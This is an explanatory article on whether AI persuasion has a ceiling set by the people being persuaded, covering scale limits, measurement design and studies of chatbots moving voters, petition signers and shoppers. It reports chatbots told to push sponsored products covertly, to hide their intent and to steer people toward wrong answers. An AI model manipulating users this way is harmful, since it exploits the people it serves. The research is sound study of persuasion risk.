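# How to measure whether AI persuasion has a ceiling set by human receivers

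## What a receiver ceiling is and what else can look like one

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, want or do. Researchers study it mainly through experiments in which volunteers discuss a political or practical question with a chatbot in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems now change minds more than expert humans do in such conversations. Nobody knows how much more persuasive stronger systems could become. In an AFP report that Vanguard carried in December 2025, David Rand, a Cornell professor and a senior author of two large studies of chatbots and voters, named the "upper limit" of AI persuasion as a subject for further work.

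A receiver ceiling is a limit on persuasion that comes from the people being persuaded (the receivers), so a more capable persuader, whether human or AI, could not exceed it. There may be such a limit because people hold some convictions too firmly for any argument to change, or let a stranger change their views only so much. Better models will add little to the dangers or uses of AI persuasion if the ceiling is close to what current systems achieve, but could add a great deal if it is far higher.

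### A persuasion experiment in numbers

Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot argues for a charge on cars entering a city centre. They recruit 1,000 residents and ask each to rate the idea from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely for). The average is 45. They then randomly assign half the residents to a fifteen-minute chat with a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other half chat with a chatbot about cooking. This second group is an active control, meaning a comparison group that has a similar conversation on an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone rates the charge again, and the average is 57 in the persuasion group and 47 in the control group.

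The persuasive effect is 57 − 47 = 10 percentage points (pp). The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument for the charge, perhaps because of a news story or because people reconsidered when they saw the question again. Chats were assigned at random, so the persuasion group's 12-point rise should include the same 2 points.

The 10 pp difference is an estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the difference between two groups of 500 has a standard error of √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 13 pp. The difference is also an average. It could mean that all 500 receivers moved by 10 pp, or that 100 of them moved by 50 pp and 400 did not move. This distinction matters for whether there is a ceiling, because a better persuader might still move those 400, or it might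 be that no persuader can.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed a similar plan with ten British policy proposals. They averaged three 0–100 ratings before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and their control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Other researchers count the people who change their answer instead of measuring movement on a scale. Rand told AFP that chatbots had moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that about one in ten respondents there switched their stated vote. The two figures are similar, but the first measures how far opinions moved and the second measures how many people switched.

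### Defining the ceiling

Suppose researchers repeat the experiment with increasingly capable persuaders, keeping the same kind of receivers, topic, medium and amount of time. If E(c), the persuasive effect of a persuader with capability c, approaches but never exceeds some value L as c grows, then L is the limit under those conditions. L is a receiver ceiling if the receivers are what prevents a larger effect. A plateau is only an observed flattening across the persuaders tested, whatever the cause.

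On this definition, there is no single ceiling for humanity. Commuters who drive into the city every day might have a ceiling of 8 pp on the car charge and 40 pp on a trade rule they had never heard of. Receivers also differ in how far current systems move them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuasion fell by 3.9 pp for each standard deviation of "need for cognition", a taste for effortful thinking. Expertise in physics or logic gave no measurable protection, and experts in probability were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade. A sample full of people who like effortful thinking would therefore probably show a smaller effect, but it might not have a lower ceiling. A stronger persuader might close the gap between them and other people, and data on current persuaders can't show whether it would.

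The ceiling can be calculated exactly for one idealised receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who initially believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and who convicts whenever guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can design the investigation as he likes, but the judge knows the design and he must report the result honestly. Without an investigation, she always acquits. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor's best design gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get the same incriminating result. Because a defendant with that result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, the judge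 convicts all 60, which is the most the prosecutor can achieve.

No prosecutor can do better. Because the judge knows how the investigation works, her beliefs across all cases must average 0.3, which is where she started. She convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. If she convicts in a share p of cases, then 0.5 × p cannot be more than 0.3, so p cannot be more than 0.6. Without an investigation she would convict no one, so the most an investigation can add is 60 pp. This ceiling depends on the judge's starting belief and on how sure she must be to convict. It would be 20 pp if she started at 0.1. The ceiling also depends on which outcome is measured. No investigation can change her average belief in guilt across all defendants, so the ceiling for that outcome is zero.

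Real receivers rarely know how a persuader chose its evidence, and a chatbot, unlike the prosecutor, can say false things. So we can't infer the ceiling for chatbots from the 60 pp. But the example shows that a receiver with no stubbornness or bias can have a ceiling well short of complete persuasion.

Everything above concerns the effect at the end of one conversation. People who worry about AI persuasion usually have lasting or society-wide change in mind, which has a separate ceiling. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 pp, one voter in twenty has one, and a fifth of the effect survives until election day. The average effect across the electorate is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 pp. A persuader twice as good would raise this to 0.2 pp, while reaching half of all voters with the original persuader would raise it to 1 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, in real campaigns,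 the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get fourteen minutes of sustained attention from people who aren't being paid. They also found that most of the effect had disappeared five to ten months later.

How much persuasion changes a society also depends on how people react to each other. Some commentators compare persuasion to a thermostat because they expect a harder push from one side to bring a harder push from the other, but this doesn't hold for peer pressure, where each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. Many conversations might also add up to more than any single one could achieve. The ceiling on one conversation is therefore not enough to predict how much a society would change.

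### Five explanations for the same plateau

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The results suggest a cause for this plateau other than the receivers. Larger models seemed to owe their advantage merely to task completion, meaning they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject. A model that already does both can't gain more by doing so, even if its readers could be persuaded much further. In a news item, Bocconi University treated the plateau as knowledge of "the ceiling", though it added that tailored arguments or conversation might shift the limits.

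To see how many explanations a plateau allows, take three successive models with persuasive effects of 6, 10 and 10 pp.

Perhaps the receivers mostly agreed to begin with. If they started at an average of 90 on a 100-point scale, the scale can record an average increase of at most 10 points. The third model may have left them much more firmly convinced than the second did, but this limit, called a scale bound, could hide the difference.

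Or perhaps each persuader could send only one text message of 160 characters. The second model already finds the best sentence that fits, and the third could write forty more good ones but has no room for them. This is a channel limit, which comes from the medium and the time available. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately imposed one in their 2026 study. When they restricted an AI to the typing speed and message length of human debaters, its effect fell by about 4 percentage points. The line between channel and receiver is partly a convention. Reading speed is a fact about people, but it makes sense to count it as part of the channel because extra time would relieve the limit.

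The third model may also be no better at persuading than the second. Suppose its developer made it a stronger programmer and trained it to present both sides of political questions, and the researchers gave it a one-line instruction to persuade. Better elicitation (the prompting, training and tools that bring out the most a model can do) might have produced 15 pp. This is a realistic concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model scale was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp, and that differences in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could easily outweigh that gain.

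Persuaders might stop improving even if receivers set no limit. A developer can automatically check a million computer programs and train a model on the results. Nobody can check as easily whether a message changed someone's mind, and models get little practice on live humans. Finding a persuasive message may also be computationally hard. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that one general form of persuasion, choosing which information to disclose or how to frame it to raise someone's belief in a claim, is NP-complete. For such problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary political topics may be much easier. Still, it shows how persuasion could plateau because the persuader cannot find the framing that would convince the receiver.

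Some positions have few good arguments. The case for renaming a side street after a local botanist may rest on three decent points, and the second model finds all three, so the third has none to add. On immigration or taxes, the third model might still persuade the same receivers more than the second does. A shortage of arguments limits an honest persuader sooner than one willing to make things up.

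Sometimes the receivers will be the limit. Suppose a third of them regard the matter as part of their faith and no words will move them, while the rest will move 15 points on a stranger's word but no further. The average effect is then two thirds of 15, or 10 pp, and it stays there even though the scale has room, the chat can continue, and the third model has plenty of new arguments.

These causes can all be present at once, and the data will show only the lowest limit. If the channel limits persuasion to 10 percentage points and the receivers would limit it to 18, three successive models can all score 10 without revealing the receivers' limit.

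### Is a low ceiling likely?

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, describes two camps in a debate, much older than chatbots, over how easily people are persuaded. One camp thinks people are credulous and persuaders can exploit their social and cognitive biases. The other thinks people are canny and make mistakes mainly when a false belief does them little harm, which would explain why political campaigns and advertising have such small effects overall. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier belongs to the second camp, and argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that we underrate ordinary people's judgement. If he is right, a low receiver ceiling is plausible for bad arguments but less so for good ones, since canny people ought to change their minds when someone shows them a sound reason.

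Sceptics on internet forums about advanced AI tend to start from the idea that tasks differ in how much skill they allow. Noughts and crosses has a low skill ceiling, since two careful children can play it perfectly, while chess has a very high one. Domains like chess have clear rules, a definite score and little noise, whereas persuasion involves unpredictable people who push back when they sense an attempt to steer them. The sceptics add that no politician has repeatedly risen to power in different countries, that hypnosis works mostly on willing people, and that success in sales depends largely on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Another argument is that persuasion, unlike mathematics, has mattered to human survival for so long that evolution may already have made our minds nearly as good at it as minds can get.

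These arguments do not all support a receiver ceiling equally well. The small differences among competent salespeople could reflect limits in customers or in salespeople. Unpredictability limits a persuader who must write one speech for a million people more than one in a private conversation, where each reply makes the receiver's next reaction easier to guess. One participant in these discussions accepted a modest limit for mass messages but rejected it for individuals. Evolution could equally have made people good at resisting persuasion, but neither possibility shows how far a persuader with quite different abilities would get.

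One argument against a low ceiling comes from the distribution of human talent. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the most charismatic politicians with the fastest sprinters. If nature limited running speed to 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched together at 15 and nobody would stand out. Instead, there are few sprinters near the top and one champion who stands out, which suggests that the champion's speed reflects the number of humans rather than a physical limit. Alexander expects the same to be true of charisma.

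Alexander's proposed test, looking for bunching among persuaders, can be run on experimental data. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two studies. They detected no real differences in persuasiveness among 56 elite debaters, but each debater had fewer than twenty conversations, so the data had little power to reveal any. Across all their groups of humans, the typical spread between persuaders within a group was only about 0.7 percentage points. By Alexander's reasoning, that looks like a limit. It was one, but apparently not one set by the receivers, because AI systems that could write faster and at greater length exceeded it. Bunching therefore shows that something limits persuaders but doesn't identify the cause.

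The other leading argument is that most people are immune to any given cult leader or salesman but susceptible to someone, so a system with the strengths of every human persuader would far exceed each of them. Whether it would depends on how much the groups each persuader can win over overlap. Imagine five persuaders who each win over 20% of a town. If they win different people, a system that can imitate all five, and can tell whom to imitate with whom, wins everybody. If they all win the same gullible 20%, the system wins only that 20%, and the other 80% have what looks like a receiver ceiling. Researchers could find out which case is nearer the truth by checking whether different persuaders move different people.

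*Artificial Influence* (2023) adds advantages that no human has: an AI can draft many replies and send the best, never tires, and has no reputation to protect. These are all facts about the persuader, so they make it likely that AI will reach whatever ceiling exists but don't show how high it is. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds it incomprehensible that anyone expects advanced AI to stay relatively unpersuasive, separates the claim that some upper bound exists from the claim that we are at or near it. The first is almost trivially true, because a persuader can at most persuade everyone. The second needs its own evidence, which none of the sceptics' general arguments supplies. Their opponents have no grounds for a particular higher figure either.

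### What would refute a proposed ceiling

"No persuader can move these receivers by more than 10 pp" is a claim about every possible persuader, so one counterexample refutes it. If one team measures an effect of 14 pp with a confidence interval from 12 to 16, and a second team gets much the same result, the claim is false even if every later persuader stays below 10 pp. Results between 8 and 10 pp from twenty models would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't prove it, because a twenty-first model may still exceed 10 pp.

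The counterexample needs replication because a persuader can appear to beat the ceiling by chance. If twenty persuaders each have a true effect of exactly 10 percentage points, on average one of them will test as significantly above 10 at the 5% level. When Hackenburg and colleagues looked for individual humans who beat the AI, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if all the humans had been exactly as good as the AI. Repeating the same design is not enough, because it would also repeat any demand effect, in which receivers guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly.

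A counterexample must also test the same conditions and behaviour as the claim. AI systems have since achieved effects of about 14 percentage points in conversations on British policy, but this does not refute a limit on single written messages about American issues, because the medium, country and topics are all different. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. Changing people's opinions on policy does not refute the persuasion prediction, since agreeing with a policy is not acting against one's interests. Getting people to give away part of a £1 bonus, which AI did better than professional fundraisers, is closer to a counterexample, though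 the stakes were tiny and the donors may have been glad to give.

A model's failure to exceed a supposed ceiling is evidence that the ceiling exists, and the evidence is stronger if the model would probably have exceeded that level without a ceiling. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of a ceiling at 10 pp. A slightly better model, which would have had a 20% chance of clearly beating 10 pp if there were no ceiling, fails to do so. Your confidence in the ceiling should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If the new model is so much stronger that it would have had a 90% chance, the same failure raises your confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. But a 90% chance is hard to justify. It assumes that the scale can register larger effects, the conversation is long enough, the topic offers many arguments and the model is persuading as well as it can, because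 a model held to 10 pp by any of these other limits would fail in the same way.

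## Which outcomes to measure, and the limits of rating scales

The end of a rating scale is the easiest of these limits to reach by accident. On a 0–100 scale, if the control group starts at an average of M and stays there, the largest effect any persuader can produce is 100 − M. In the car charge example, the control group finished at 47, so the largest possible effect was 53 pp. The chatbot's effect was 10 pp, far below that limit.

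The scale limits the measured effect of persuasion well before the average reaches the top, because some people reach the maximum before others. Suppose half the residents rate the charge 100 and the other half rate it 40. The average is 70, but a persuader who can move anyone with enough room on the scale by 20 points will raise it by only 10, since half the residents can't go any higher.

### Equal shifts that look unequal

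Points near the end of a scale may also be harder to gain than points in the middle. One way to express this is to treat a rating as a probability and convert it to odds, so that 80 becomes 80 to 20, or 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no upper limit. Suppose a conversation adds 0.6 to everyone's log-odds, which multiplies their odds by about 1.8. People who start at 40 have odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.21, a rating of about 55. People who start at 80 have odds of 4, which rise to 7.3, a rating of about 88. The same shift in log-odds adds about 15 points in the first group and 8 in the second, even though nobody has reached 100.

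Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they compared AI with expert human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 8.7 percentage points for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. The researchers note that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

Room on the scale could account for the whole gap. If the two groups had started at 30 and 75, say, they would have had 70 and 25 points of room, and the AI's advantage would have been 12% of the available room among the more opposed and 15% among the more favourable. But the favourable group could also have been resistant for reasons unrelated to the scale. They may have already heard the best arguments, or perhaps no argument would have moved them beyond "mostly in favour". Both explanations predict a smaller AI advantage at the 75th percentile.

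More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because whether an effect is the same for everyone depends on how the scale is spaced. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) gives the example of a job-training programme that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount but raises the logarithm of their earnings by different amounts. It also proves that if the cumulative distributions of outcomes for the treated and control groups never cross, it is possible to stretch and squeeze the scale, without changing the order of any answers, until the two curves are a constant distance apart. An effect that seems to fade among supporters may therefore be uniform on a differently spaced scale. Whether that spacing is sensible depends on what the points mean, and opinion ratings have no natural unit such as pounds or centimetres.

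Individuals' final ratings help show whether the scale is too short. If supporters cluster at 100, the end of the scale is probably limiting their scores. If they start at 75 and settle around 80, the end of the scale didn't stop them, although the remaining points may still be unusually hard to gain. But a cluster at 100 can be hard to interpret. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and found that their slider answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Many people seem to treat a slider as a choice of three answers, so 100 may mean anything from simple agreement to extreme conviction.

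### Giving receivers room to move

The simplest remedy is to recruit people who disagree. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average effect was 9.4 pp among all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed. In the most persuasive conditions, the figures were 15.9 and 26.5 pp, so a limit of 16 pp for everybody would have been far too low for opponents. A control group matters here because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time, even if nobody persuades them.

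Recruiting only opponents of a policy costs money, and the result won't describe the public as a whole. If one person in five opposes the policy, researchers must screen 5,000 people to find 1,000 opponents. When a policy is very popular, its few opponents may also be unusually stubborn. A less restrictive option is to choose issues on which opinion starts near the middle, as the same researchers did for their first ten issues.

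Another option is to argue in both directions, so that people who start at 80 have 80 points of room to move down. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, did this in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They counted people who crossed the midpoint to the AI's side separately from those who already leaned that way and became more certain. Counting crossings distorts the results in a different way, because a move from 48 to 52 counts but a much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't. Reversing the direction can also change the strength of the argument, since the case against a policy may be weaker than the case for it.

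Researchers can also extend the scale by adding questions that are harder to agree with. For the car charge, they might ask whether residents would accept a six-month trial, then a permanent charge of £5, then £15, then £15 with no exemption for their own street. Two people who both answer 100 to the first question may differ on the last. Averaging several questions extends the range only if some of them are harder than others.

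Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *The As-If Machine*, which tests an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under some future policy. In a first experiment, on science funding, answers to two attitude questions moved by only 0.16 standard deviations relative to a written story and 0.10 relative to writing about something unrelated. They couldn't tell whether the system had little effect or had changed an attitude they hadn't measured. In a second experiment they used seven 0–100 sliders, partly to avoid ceiling effects, and the differences were 0.54 and 0.67. We can't attribute the increase to the sliders, because the topic also changed, to satellite security. A model with three distinct attitudes (how important the problem is, how much to spend on it, and whether to oppose cuts) also fitted the new answers much better than a model with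 one, so harder questions may measure a different attitude as well as a wider range of the original one.

Among the remedies that need only a new calculation, the easiest is to divide the effect by the room left on the scale. In the log-odds example, the group that started at 40 gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%, and the group that started at 80 gained 8 of a possible 20, or 40%. Supporters moved less than the others in percentage points, more as a share of room, and exactly as much in log-odds. Because the choice of measure can determine which group looks more persuadable, a researcher should make it before seeing the data. Shares of room can also be extreme for individuals near the top, where a move from 98 to 100 counts as 100% and a slip from 98 to 90 as −400%, so it is safer to calculate the share from group averages.

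Latent-variable models assume that each person has an underlying attitude with no upper limit, which the rating records only roughly. One such model, the Tobit model, treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more" and uses everyone else's answers to estimate how far beyond 100 those people would have gone. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, usually a bell curve, and nobody can check that shape beyond the end of the scale.

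A model also can't recover information that the answers don't contain. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) illustrates this with simulated exams. As the simulated candidates became abler, the share with perfect scores rose from 0.2% to about 25%, and the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth fell from 369 to 43. A different type of scale gave almost identical figures, because no model can separate candidates who get everything right. Similarly, if a quarter of receivers answer 100 to every question, researchers need harder questions to tell those receivers apart.

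### Answers and actions with a price

Participants also lose nothing by giving an insincere rating. They can move from 50 to 70 out of politeness, or because of a demand effect. Researchers can discourage this by paying people for accurate predictions. Suppose they ask how likely it is that the car charge will cut traffic by a tenth within a year, and pay £1 minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happens, 0 if not). Participants then expect to earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 79p by saying 70%, but only 70p by saying 100%.

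Paying for predictions works only for claims that somebody can eventually check. No result will show whether the charge is fair, and people can change their minds about fairness without changing their predictions. Payment doesn't remove the scale bound either, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Log-odds help in principle, but with this payment rule the difference between saying 99% and 99.9% is worth a tiny fraction of a penny, so few people will choose carefully between them.

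Actions can span a much wider range of effort and expense. Akbulut and colleagues used a short series of increasingly demanding ones. After discussing a public policy, participants could agree to sign a petition, then write a statement of support, then give up part of a $3 bonus in steps of 10%. Every such series still has an upper limit. The contest between AI and professional canvassers measured donations from a £1 bonus, which couldn't exceed £1 however persuaded the donor was.

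An action that almost everyone or almost no one takes is a poor measure of persuasion, so a cash offer has to be an amount that some people will accept and others will refuse. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much people valued an e-book they had just chosen by offering them cash instead. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2, which would have hidden nearly any difference between groups. At $1, about 35% kept the book.

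A study looking for a ceiling could therefore assign prices at random, asking some people to give up 25p and others £1, £5 or £20. If two models have the same effect at 25p but the newer one has a larger effect at £5, the plateau at 25p came from the measure rather than the receivers. This design is expensive, because each participant must actually have £20 to give up, and it puts only a quarter of the participants at each price.

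### Petitions and donations

Measuring actions as well as attitudes would add little if whatever changed minds also changed behaviour to the same degree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Some participants spent an average of seven minutes discussing one of eight real petitions with an AI model, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. To count as having signed, people had to go to the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign, and click to sign.

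In the first experiment, persuasion raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 pp. It also led participants to give 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4, which again suggests that small bonuses limit the effect this measure can show. Participants were also 11.3 pp more likely to let that organisation have money they had raised instead of switching it to another charity. The effect was much smaller on a tedious task in which each click, up to 100, earned the organisation 3p. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

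The second experiment used mostly new prompts, and two of its four models were new. Petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, and participants were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation. Their stated support for the petition, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on so few points. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the true correlation could still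 be moderate in the first experiment and even strong in the second. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may well have been more likely to sign.

The effects of the different strategies are better evidence. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence about the issue was at or near the top for changing attitudes, but it came last of the eight strategies for signing, with an effect of 16.2 pp. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 pp, and helping people plan when and how they would act came second, at 21.2 pp. The information prompt may not always come last, since in the first experiment it did about as well on signing as other prompts, but its advantage on attitudes didn't extend to signing in either experiment. Similarly, when people said they had learned more from a version of the AI,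 that version tended to change attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not get more signatures.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The old political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters is a more natural explanation for this than the limits of the rating scale. Supporters who have never signed can still do so even though they have almost no room to move up the scale, but a check by the researchers indicated that this did not explain the difference.

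A ceiling on one outcome therefore may not apply to another. Successive models might stop changing attitudes because everyone willing to reconsider has done so, yet keep getting better at persuading sympathisers to sign. The choice of outcome also affects elicitation. If a team picks the prompt that works best on ratings and then finds that signing has stopped rising, the reason may only be that the prompt is poorly suited to getting people to sign.

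All these actions required little of participants, whom the researchers had paid to take part. Signing a petition is closer to political influence than rating an opinion on a slider, but it is still far from changing a vote or giving up a weekend to campaign.

Other experiments show similar mismatches. Akbulut and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with cards that presented a one-sided case. On public policy, the AI was better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions, but not detectably better at getting them to donate. In a task about investments, it changed beliefs and got people to stake more of their own bonus, but didn't make them noticeably more likely to ask for professional advice. In a task about health supplements, it increased neither kind of action. The cards were unusually persuasive there, which may partly explain the AI's smaller advantage.

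The wording of a question can produce such a mismatch even when no actions are measured. In the four-week study by Carrillo and colleagues, people who began highly convinced of their original arguments mostly stayed that way, but many still said that the conversations had changed their opinion. A researcher who asked only about conviction might have concluded that there was a ceiling. Neither answer is strong evidence for or against a ceiling, because no group had a non-persuasive conversation for comparison, and the website prompted people to challenge the chatbot's claims in the first rounds. The evidence is also too weak to support the "only" in the study's title, since a more persuasive system might have moved the people whom these chatbots did not.

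### Purchases

Persuasion can shift buying decisions much more than political opinions. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Sponsored books were chosen by 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page that put those books near the top. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to push them.

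Comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of persuasion, which added 34.4 percentage points. The persuasion worked partly by making unsponsored books less appealing, through warnings and flat descriptions. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the rate to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the rate to 40.7%, apparently because it had to push less hard.

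Most people hold no prior view about which of several unfamiliar novels to read, and they lose little by choosing the wrong one. The gap between these 34 points and the 10 or so that chatbots achieve on policy therefore doesn't show that shoppers have a higher ceiling than voters. The 61.2% is not a ceiling for shoppers either, because the sponsored books were selected at random and many must have been a poor match for the reader. A seller who could choose which books to promote to whom would probably do better with the same chatbot.

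The chatbot had a very large effect on which book people picked, but no detectable effect on whether they would trade it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people whom the chatbot had steered were no more willing to give up their choice. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so their attachment can't have been strong. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 pp in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot and hardly changed in the search group.

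## Running a survey experiment and ruling out demand effects

Three survey experiments like the car charge example show how the standard design works and where it can mislead. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or each other. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid participants took a quiz while a human or an AI steered them towards right or wrong answers.

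### The steps in order

A survey experiment starts with preregistration, a dated plan that names the main outcome, the sample size, the grounds for excluding participants and the analysis. Without one, researchers could run forty tests and report only the two or so that were significant by chance. One of Nature's referees raised a similar objection to the election study, counting more than 40 statistical models in its supplement. The *Peer Review File* shows that the authors first replied that each experiment had only one or two preregistered main outcomes, but later corrected for multiple testing. The main results held, but one comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics was no longer significant, so they deleted the sentence interpreting it.

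Researchers recruit enough people to detect the difference they care about. Liu and colleagues simulated their experiment 1,000 times and concluded that 1,050 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. If a study is too small, researchers may miss a slight improvement between models and mistake it for a plateau.

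Participants then rate the topic before they meet the persuader. This shows how far each person's rating can still move and makes the estimate more precise. In the car charge example, where ratings had a standard deviation of 25, the standard error was 1.6 pp. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and the analysis adjusts for the first rating, the unexplained standard deviation falls to 25 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 11, and the standard error falls to 0.7 pp. Without the first rating, the same precision would require about five times as many people. But asking early can reveal what the study is about, or make people reluctant to contradict themselves 15 minutes later. Researchers can hide the question among others or ask it a few days earlier.

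Participants give their first rating before they are randomly assigned to a group, so the group can't affect that rating. The assignment is random because people who choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot may already be changing their minds.

An active control accounts for the effects of a conversation other than persuasion, such as tiring people or giving them time to think. None of the three studies had a conventional one. Lin and colleagues compared people whom the AI had pushed in opposite directions, so the gap between their groups combines two effects. The share choosing Kamala Harris was 3.1 points higher after pro-Harris conversations than after pro-Trump ones, but the pro-Harris conversations had raised it by only 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues' control group took the quiz alone and could move on from each question after 20 seconds, while everyone with a persuader had to spend at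 least two minutes on it. If the extra time improved people's answers, the study overstates the benefit of honest persuaders and understates the harm done by dishonest ones.

Researchers keep the length and number of turns in the conversation the same for every group. They save the transcripts to check whether the persuader followed its instructions. Afterwards, participants answer the first question again, with its wording unchanged.

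Dropouts can undo the random assignment. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, so the 500 people in the persuasion group would still give an average rating of 45. If 50 firm opponents, who average 10, get annoyed and leave, the other 450 average (500 × 45 − 50 × 10) / 450, or about 49, and the chatbot seems to have an effect of 4 pp. Adjusting for first ratings reduces this error but doesn't remove it if the people who left would also have moved less than those who stayed.

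The safest analysis therefore compares everyone assigned to each group, including people who abandoned the chat. This estimates the intention-to-treat effect. It requires a final rating from the people who left, so the survey should still ask them for one. In the US election experiment, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who completed the first questions finished the study. The authors told the referees that dropout did not differ detectably between groups, but their software saved only complete conversations, so they couldn't see when people had given up.

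### Voters

The US experiment ran in late August and early September 2024. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that knew their preference. They moved by about 3 points on average. In Canada and Poland, vote choice shifted by about 10 points among people who had favoured the other candidate. For a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, a less familiar subject, one referee put the effect at roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup.

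The small US effect is not good evidence that Americans have a low ceiling, because many participants were already at 0 or 100. The authors add that Americans had heard a lot about Trump, that a two-party race may differ from a multi-party one, and that the US chatbot also had to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting, which may have muddled its message.

One referee objected that moving from 100 to 98 takes a participant no effort and changes no vote. The authors replied that they had also asked people how they would vote, and those answers shifted by about 2 points in the US. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their review, pointed out that it was unsurprising that the chatbot argued politely and with facts, since it had been instructed to. In the Polish experiment, the authors therefore instructed one version to persuade without saying how. It used nearly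 the same strategies, and its effect differed from the standard version's by −1.8 points, with a confidence interval from −6.3 to 2.7. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence made it clearly less persuasive in both Canada and Poland.

### Debaters

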